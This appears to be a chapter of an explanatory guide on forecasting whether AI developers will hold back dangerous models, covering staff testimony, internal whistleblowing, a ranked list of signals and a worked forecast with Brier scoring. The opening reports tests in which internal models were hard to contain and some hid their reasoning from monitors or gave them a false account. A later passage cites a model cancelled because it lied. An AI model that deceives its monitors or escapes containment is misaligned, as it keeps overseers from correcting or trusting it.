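For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told her many employees no longer believed the newest internal models could be released safely. In tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or given them a false version. Staff were debating whether to keep such models inside the companies for good, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Several said their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and researchers feared the executives would put profit first.

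OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and mentioned a delay to pretraining that Amodei announced publicly six days later.

Two dozen people are enough to show that a debate is going on, but not how many of their colleagues agree with them. OpenAI alone has about 4,500 employees, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could check the claims about how the models behaved in tests, which makes those claims more useful than the ones about opinion.

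If developers do start keeping their best models to themselves, staff testimony will matter more. The public can see when a company releases a model, but employees may be the only people who know when it decides to let a dangerous model write its code.

### How well staff predict trouble

In *Tone at the Bottom*, Campbell and Shang (2021) tested whether employees' anonymous reviews on the website Glassdoor predict later offenses by their companies. The data covered more than 4,000 listed companies from 2008 to 2016, according to Wadds' *Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct*.

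Campbell and Shang looked for words that appeared more often in reviews of companies that later broke the law than in reviews of similar companies that did not. Some were obvious, such as "unethical" and "harass", and others described everyday pressure, such as "overtime" and "push". They combined the words into an index and tested it on data they had not used to build it. The index rose before violations came to light and fell while regulators were enforcing the law. It improved even predictions that already used a company's size, industry, profits, press coverage and past violations.

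Adding the reviews improved the predictions only slightly. Given one company that went on to break the rules in several years and one that did not, a statistical model picked the offender correctly 80.0% of the time without the reviews and 81.7% with them, or about 17 fewer mistakes per thousand pairs. For criminal offenses the gain was about the same size and could have been chance.

The reviews helped most over longer periods and for companies with little history of violations. That is encouraging for predicting how AI developers will behave, since their records are short. But most of the offenses in the study were ordinary, such as underpaying staff or misleading customers, and many employees can see those, while only a few people may know why a company approved a particular model.

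Wells Fargo staff opened millions of fake accounts to meet sales targets. Some employees described the pressure on Glassdoor years before regulators fined the bank, and one wrote that everyone lied about their numbers. Yet the same reviewers gave the bank four or five stars out of five. A forecaster will therefore learn more by asking an AI developer's staff how long they had to test the last model and who could have delayed its release than by asking whether they trust their leaders.

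It also matters which employees are speaking. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction* summarizes a study that found employees' ratings of their companies fell while the misconduct was still secret. The fall was concentrated among older staff, those in the headquarters' home state and those likely to be managers, all of whom were better placed to know about the misconduct. By the same reasoning, a warning from someone who wrote the safety reports should count for more than one from someone in sales.

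### When silence is the worse sign

Many internal complaints may be a better sign about a company than few. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied the internal reporting systems of more than 900 listed companies and found that companies that used their systems more actively faced fewer lawsuits later, as they explain in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). They measured use partly by the number of reports from employees.

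| One standard deviation more use of the system went with | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total paid in settlements | 8.9% less | 20.4% less |

Companies that received more internal reports did not face more complaints to regulators. Companies with weaker governance, and those whose accounts showed more signs of manipulation, used their internal reporting systems less.

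Suppose staff at one company report 40 of its 50 safety problems, while staff at another report 10 of its 100. The first company has four times as many complaints on file, but its managers are unaware of only 10 problems, compared with 90 at the second.

Stubben and Welch's study undermines the assumption that a company with few internal reports is safe. It doesn't show that reporting prevents lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and get sued less. The effects are modest, at least for the number of lawsuits, and the data came from NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*.

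The finding applies to reports that reach someone who can fix the problem. A public resignation, by contrast, often means that the person raised the problem internally without result, so OpenAI could not fairly cite Robinson's essay as a sign of healthy reporting. A good sign would be many internal safety reports with a record of what managers changed in response, but outsiders cannot currently see these for any of the large developers.

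To interpret employees' silence, one has to know what might have kept them from speaking. They may expect retaliation or think that reporting is pointless, and sometimes they can't get through. When the researcher Eugene Soltes tested the reporting channels of almost 250 firms, he met at least one obstacle, such as a bounced email, in a fifth of his attempts. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the shares of departing employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. Altman said he had not known about the provision. The silence of people who left before May 2024 is almost no evidence that they were content.

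More recently, Bot Mutiny cited reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Even if the company had good grounds, the researchers' colleagues could conclude that it is safer to keep quiet, so a drop in warnings from OpenAI staff afterwards would not be reassuring by itself.

### Those who leave and those who stay

People who resign over safety were usually already more worried than average, and having given up a well-paid job, they have a reason to believe it was necessary. Their knowledge also goes out of date. Robinson left before OpenAI introduced its November controls, so what he wrote can't show whether they work. But giving up valuable shares to leave is evidence that someone is sincere, though they may still be wrong.

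People who stay have newer information than people who left, and more reasons to be comfortable with what they see. They own shares, they like their colleagues, and they may have grown used to practices that would alarm a newcomer. Some stay because they think they can do more good inside, which gives them a reason to overestimate their influence.

Departures also change what the remaining staff appear to think. If 40 of 100 researchers are seriously worried and 20 of those 40 leave, the worried share falls from 40% to 25%. A survey would show growing confidence in the company even though nobody had changed their mind.

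Testimony is stronger when people with opposite incentives agree. Coxon had left Anthropic, while Hubinger still worked there and had a senior post to protect, yet Hubinger conceded the main point. They had shared an employer and probably much of the same outlook, so their agreement counts for less than that of two independent observers. It is still good evidence that Anthropic had no adequate plan in September, but much weaker evidence about what Anthropic will do without one, because the two men drew opposite conclusions about whether to stay.

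## Weighing the signals and making the forecast

Evidence about a single developer often conflicts. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI withheld a model that had done badly in safety tests, and within a week David Robinson, who had led the writing of the company's safety reports, said that it rushed its launches. A forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence and then combine them into a number.

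### Ranking the signals

The table ranks nine signals by how much they should move a forecast of conduct in crunch time.

| Signal | Evidence that it predicts | Cost of faking it | How often outsiders can see it | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Costly choices under similar pressure | Moderate: banks that did badly in one crisis tended to do badly in the next | High, unless the company expects a larger reward later | A few times a year at best | An incident may have left the company little choice |
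| 2. Present finances and competitive position | Good for workplace injuries and lenient testing, untested for AI | High, since auditors and customers would notice | Often, especially at listed companies | A rich company can still feel pressed by a high target |
| 3. How earlier decisions were made | Moderate, but mostly from case studies such as NASA | High if nobody wrote the documents for outsiders | Rarely, mostly after disasters and lawsuits | Hindsight makes ordinary warnings look decisive |
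| 4. Who can say no | Thin: a few cases, including OpenAI's board in 2023 | Low on paper, high once somebody has used the power | The formal power often, its use hardly ever | A legal power can fail when staff or investors resist |
| 5. Changes to rules, and their timing | Thin: a handful of AI cases | High for loosening, low for tightening | Nearly always, if someone keeps the old versions | The company may be correcting an honest mistake |
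| 6. Specific staff testimony | Weak but measured: staff reviews slightly improved predictions of offences | Moderate, since people who leave may give up shares | Several times a year | Those who leave worry more than average, and their knowledge ages |
| 7. Checked disclosures | Thin: outside checks at AI developers are new | Depends on what the checker can see | Increasingly often | Companies behave better while someone is watching |
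| 8. Ratings | Weak: they measure mainly what companies publish | Low | About once a year | Several ratings draw on the same documents |
| 9. Leaders' statements | Weak: signers of the Business Roundtable pledge treated workers no better | Almost nothing | Every week | Sincere leaders may still do what competition rewards |

Choices that required a sacrifice get the most weight. A company that would give in under pressure has to lose something to make the same choices, and behaviour under pressure seems to persist in a way that ordinary behaviour does not. The best evidence of that persistence is the study of banks, which measured losses rather than choices, so even the top signal has only moderate support.

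The evidence on finances is better in one respect, because Cohn and Wardlaw came closer to showing that a shortage of cash causes injuries than anyone has come to showing that a past choice causes a later one. Finances still rank second because rivals in the same race are under much the same pressure, so knowing about it helps more in predicting when developers will give way than which of them will. A forecaster comparing one developer in two different years should reverse the order.

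Decision-making ranks above formal powers because the O-ring files would have been a good guide to NASA's next launch decision, whereas OpenAI's directors found in 2023 that their legal power to dismiss Sam Altman was not enough to keep him out. But once a safety committee has blocked a profitable release and the chief executive has accepted the decision, that counts as a costly choice and belongs at the top of the table.

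Loosening a safety rule is stronger evidence of how a company will behave than tightening one. No company gains admirers by pretending to loosen its safety rules, so a loosening is believable, but almost any company could tighten a rule that it doesn't expect to matter. Nobody has yet counted what companies did after each kind of change, so this signal gets moderate weight.

Staff testimony is the only one of the lower-ranked signals that researchers have tested on thousands of companies, and it improved predictions only slightly. It is often more useful for deciding what to investigate next. If a resignation letter names a particular launch, a forecaster can look into the decision to launch, which may turn out to be much better evidence than the letter. Checked disclosures could become a stronger signal than testimony once outside evaluators have spent a few years inside the developers,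 but OpenAI admitted its first group only in November 2026.

Leaders' statements carry the least weight because leaders give up nothing by making them. For example, in September 2026 OpenAI promised to argue for international ways of deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". The promise includes no specific act or date, so it is hard to see how the company could break it.

No researcher has tested all nine signals on the same organizations, and most of the evidence comes from other industries. The order of the first four could easily be wrong. There is much better evidence for ranking the signals at the top of the table above those at the bottom than for ranking any one signal above the next.

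### A forecast from start to finish

An example question, asked on 5 December 2026, is whether within twelve months OpenAI will hold back a finished frontier model for at least 30 days because of its own safety findings, and do so within 60 days of a rival's release. OpenAI is a good choice because its record includes both restraint and broken promises.

#### Defining the terms

Most disputes about such a question come from its wording, so the forecaster should settle the terms before she looks at any cases.

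- A finished frontier model is one that the developer has finished training, has prepared for release and expects to match or beat its best public model.
- Holding back means not offering the model to the general public for 30 days after the planned date, or after the announcement if no date is known. Giving it to selected partners is not a release. A repaired successor with a new name counts as a different model.
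- The developer's own safety findings are results from its own tests. They must be the main reason it gives, or the main reason in well-sourced news reports. A government order does not count, and neither does a shortage of chips.
- A rival's release is a new flagship from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI, available to the public, in the 60 days before the decision.

The last condition makes the question about pressure, but it excludes very little, because the large developers released models so often in 2026 that a rival had nearly always released one recently.

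A "no" could result from OpenAI releasing a model that failed its tests or from all its models passing, so it is not by itself evidence that the company gave in to pressure. The forecast therefore combines the chance that a model fails with the chance that OpenAI would then hold it back.

#### Counting the cases

The question covers a year, so the simplest unit is one developer in one year. Five developers over the three years to 5 December 2026 give 15 developer-years. In each, the developer released at least one major model soon after a rival's, so the event in question could have happened in all 15.

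(The forecaster could count models instead, but she would then have to convert the rate. A 5% chance per model becomes a 34% chance over a year with eight models, since 1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34.)

On these definitions it happened twice, both times in the past year. The first case is Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Digital Citizen's *What Is Anthropic's Claude Mythos* explains that Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it considered the model too dangerous to release without significant safeguards. Anthropic worried mainly about the model's skill at finding security flaws. It let selected partners use the model through Project Glasswing. OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 only 33 days earlier.

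Anthropic released a model of this class to the public on 9 June, 63 days after the announcement. It had confidentially filed for its share sale just over a week earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). The public version, Fable 5, is the same model as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use. But *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 does not answer prompts about security, biology, chemistry or distillation (training one model on another's answers). One could say that the hold-back ended in June or that it continues for the unrestricted model, but either way it lasted more than 30 days.

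The second case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. OpenAI's decision to cancel or delay the release became public six days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, described a cancellation but added that OpenAI might still launch the model later, while NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described a delay. The difference does not affect the coding, because the model was still unreleased on 5 December, 35 days after the end of October.

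Several similar episodes do not count:

- On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra might have reached its highest danger level for hacking, but it released the model 16 days later.
- Google made Gemini 4 Argon available through a limited program on 30 September and to everyone 13 days later, which is too short whatever the reason.
- OpenAI's decision in 2019 not to release GPT-2 in full, which Digital Citizen calls the last comparable case before Mythos, falls outside the three years. So does Anthropic's delay of the first Claude. A forecaster who stretched the period to include them would also have to add all the developers that released their models on time in those years.

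#### The starting figure

If something happened *s* times on *n* occasions, a reasonable starting forecast for the next occasion is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Here that is (2 + 1)/(15 + 2), or 18%.

The formula, called the rule of succession, comes from assuming that every underlying rate between 0% and 100% is equally plausible before the forecaster sees any cases. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the plausibility of each rate *p* is proportional to *pˢ*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˢ, and the average of all the rates, weighted by plausibility, is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so something that has not happened in 15 tries gets a forecast of about 6% rather than being declared impossible.

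With only two cases in 15 developer-years, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. Even that range assumes the developer-years are independent, which they are not, since the same companies appear three times.

#### Adjusting for present conditions

OpenAI's situation in December 2026 differs from that of an average developer over the past three years. For each difference, the forecaster asks how often she would expect it at the start of a year in which a developer holds back a model, and how often at the start of a year in which the developer does not. The percentages in the table are all guesses.

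| Condition in December 2026 | Before a year with a hold-back | Before a year without one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's newest models are at or near its highest danger level | 75% | 30% | 2.5 |
| Every release needs a safety review, and outside evaluators work inside the company | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |
| Rivals are close, and the developer's rules let it relax safeguards if a rival is careless | 45% | 60% | 0.75 |

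The first ratio is the largest because a developer can hold back a model over safety findings only if its tests find something. In August OpenAI had early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might be at the Critical level, and staff told Axios in November that the newest internal models were hard to contain. GPT-6.1 Astra's bad results are similar evidence, but the starting figure already includes them, so they should not count again.

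A ratio of 1.2 is a safer estimate for the new review process than the 1.5 it might justify on its own. OpenAI introduced the process largely because its models had become more dangerous, which the first row already covers. The third ratio is below one because Google released Gemini 4 Neon in the same week that OpenAI released GPT-6.2, and a company loses more by holding back a model when customers can switch to a rival at once.

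A shortage of computing power is missing from the table because its effect could go either way. Siddiqui (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, that demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company with such a shortage gives up less by withholding a model it could hardly run anyway. But it also has a reason to describe the shortage as caution, and a hold-back caused by a shortage would not count.

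Multiplying the three ratios gives 2.25. The starting odds are 3 to 14, so the new odds are 6.75 to 14, and the forecast is 6.75/20.75, or about 33%.

The first ratio affects the forecast most. Lowering it to 1.5 would reduce the forecast to 22%, and raising it to 4 would increase the forecast to 44%.

#### Recoding the doubtful cases

Both of the cases that count can be challenged. Anthropic let some organizations use Mythos Preview, so a strict reader could call that a limited launch. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 17 to 47 days after it had meant to launch GPT-6.1 Astra. If the newer model is a repaired version of the older one, the delay may have been shorter than 30 days. OpenAI's motive is also somewhat uncertain, because NPR noted that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

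The next table shows the effect of each choice.

| Coding | Cases | Starting figure | Forecast after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both episodes count | 2 of 15 | 18% | 33% |
| Only one counts | 1 of 15 | 12% | 23% |
| Neither counts | 0 of 15 | 6% | 12% |
| Both count, latest year only | 2 of 5 | 43% | 40% |
| OpenAI's own three years only | 1 of 3 | 40% | 60% |

For the latest year alone, the forecaster should leave out the ratio of 2.5. Developers' newest models were already much more dangerous that year than in the previous two, so applying the ratio would count the same change twice. The last row is the least trustworthy because the formula's two imaginary cases have nearly as much influence as the three real ones.

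A forecaster could defend 33%, but she should publish the whole table with it, so that someone who thinks Mythos Preview was a limited launch can see that this disagreement changes the forecast by ten percentage points.

She should also revise the forecast as the year goes on. If the risk is spread evenly and nothing has happened by early June, the chance for the remaining six months is only about 18%. A new model failing its tests would be a reason to raise the forecast sharply, if outsiders learned of the failure before OpenAI decided what to do.

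### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 33% forecast that OpenAI will hold back a model scores (0.33 − 1)², or 0.45, if it does and 0.33², or 0.11, if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Forecasters do best on this score, on average, by publishing what they believe. Suppose our forecaster believes the chance is 33% but publishes 10% to sound decisive. By her own estimate, her expected score is 0.33 × 0.81 + 0.67 × 0.01, or 0.27. If she published 33%, her expected score would be lower, and therefore better, at 0.22.

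She can also use the score to test whether her adjustments help. The unadjusted forecast of 18% would score 0.67 if OpenAI held back a model and 0.03 if it did not. If her adjusted forecasts score no better than the unadjusted ones over many questions, she should stop adjusting. One question is too few to tell, so it makes sense to ask the same question about all five developers every year.

#### How forecasters have done

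Little evidence exists on how well people predict restraint by AI developers. Three public forecasts about pauses give some idea.

Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) asked whether any of those companies would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. In mid-2025 the 85 people who had answered put the chance at 2.5%. None of the three is known to have announced such a pause.

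Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events, offered a contract with a much wider definition. It pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses the development or training of any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* shows that the price in early June 2026 implied a 13% chance of this before 2027. Ten weeks later, OpenAI announced its two-week training pause.

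By 10 October traders put the odds much higher. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) took its figure from Polymarket, another betting site. No such pause at Anthropic in October appears to be public knowledge, although the company announced on 30 November that it had delayed its next pretraining run.

| Question | Forecast | Apparent outcome | Brier score |
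|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: a pause of all large training runs before 2026 | 2.5% | No | 0.001 |
| Kalshi: any safety pause by four developers before 2027 | 13% | Yes, on a plain reading | 0.76 |
| Polymarket: Anthropic pauses training in October 2026 | 40% | No | 0.16 |

The average is 0.31, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Nearly all of that comes from one question, and the exchanges' rulings could differ from these apparent outcomes, so the average doesn't show that such forecasts are useless. A more modest conclusion is that traders in June had only quiet years to go on and reacted too slowly as the models changed, though by October they may have overreacted.

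The wording of the questions also mattered a great deal. OpenAI's August pause covered some of its training. That fits the Kalshi contract but probably would not have counted under the Metaculus question, which asked about all runs above a certain size. Two people who predicted that pause equally well could have received opposite scores if one used Kalshi and the other used Metaculus.

### Common errors

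Many forecasts go wrong because the forecaster has chosen or described her cases badly. One common mistake is to study only disasters. Suppose nine out of ten organizations that suffered a disaster had earlier waived a safety rule, but so had 60 out of 100 similar organizations without a disaster. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so a waiver is only weak evidence that a disaster will follow. NASA's engineers made a similar mistake when they looked for a link between temperature and ring damage only among the flights with damaged rings.

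It is also easy to count one event several times. Gangwar, Ray and NPR all covered OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, but their three articles describe one episode and rely on the same official, Saachi Jain. The repetition is harder to spot when the episode appears under different headings, first as a choice that required sacrifice, then as proof that somebody can say no, then as a sign of honest testing. If the decision justifies tripling the odds, counting it once would raise a forecast of 18% to 39%, while counting it three times would raise it to 85%.

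Judging a choice by its outcome distorts the record of both cautious and careless companies. OpenAI had to decide how to release GPT-2 before anyone knew whether it would cause a catastrophe. Many people criticized its caution at the time, but the fact that no catastrophe followed doesn't make the episode a false alarm. Likewise, a company that skips its tests before releasing a model is careless even if no harm follows. The forecaster can guard against this error by filling in the record sheet before she looks at the outcome.

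Unseen episodes are a bigger problem, since nobody can count them. The public first heard of Anthropic's Mythos model in March 2026 because of a data leak, according to Fortune. Without the leak or the April announcement, outsiders might never have known that the company was holding anything back. If two other developer-years each contained an unreported hold-back, the starting figure should be 5/17, or 29%, instead of 18%. The 18% figure is still the right one for a question that depends on public evidence, though 29% would be a better guide to how developers behave.

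Some of the missing episodes are bad ones. A developer that releases a model despite poor test results has good reason not to disclose them. Suppose a model failed its tests in ten of the 15 developer-years and the developer held it back in only two of those ten. Developers would have released a failed model in the other eight, but the public record would contain two hold-backs and no breaches. Outside evaluators with access to both the test results and the release decisions could supply the missing figure.

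Forecasters also tend to judge companies they like more generously, and the two cases in the worked forecast are easy to interpret either way. Someone who admires Anthropic could call Mythos Preview a sacrifice and GPT-6.1 Astra a faulty product that nobody would have bought. Someone who prefers OpenAI could call GPT-6.1 Astra a sacrifice and Mythos Preview an exclusive launch for favoured partners. Each would count one case out of 15 and arrive at the same 23%, so the bias would show only when one of them compared the two companies.

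One remedy is to give the record sheets, with the names removed, to a second person who codes them independently. Famous episodes are easy to recognize, so this works only partly. Even careful coders will disagree. The two researchers who scored the White House commitments disagreed on about a quarter of their answers. When coders disagree about an episode, the forecaster should calculate the forecast with each coding.
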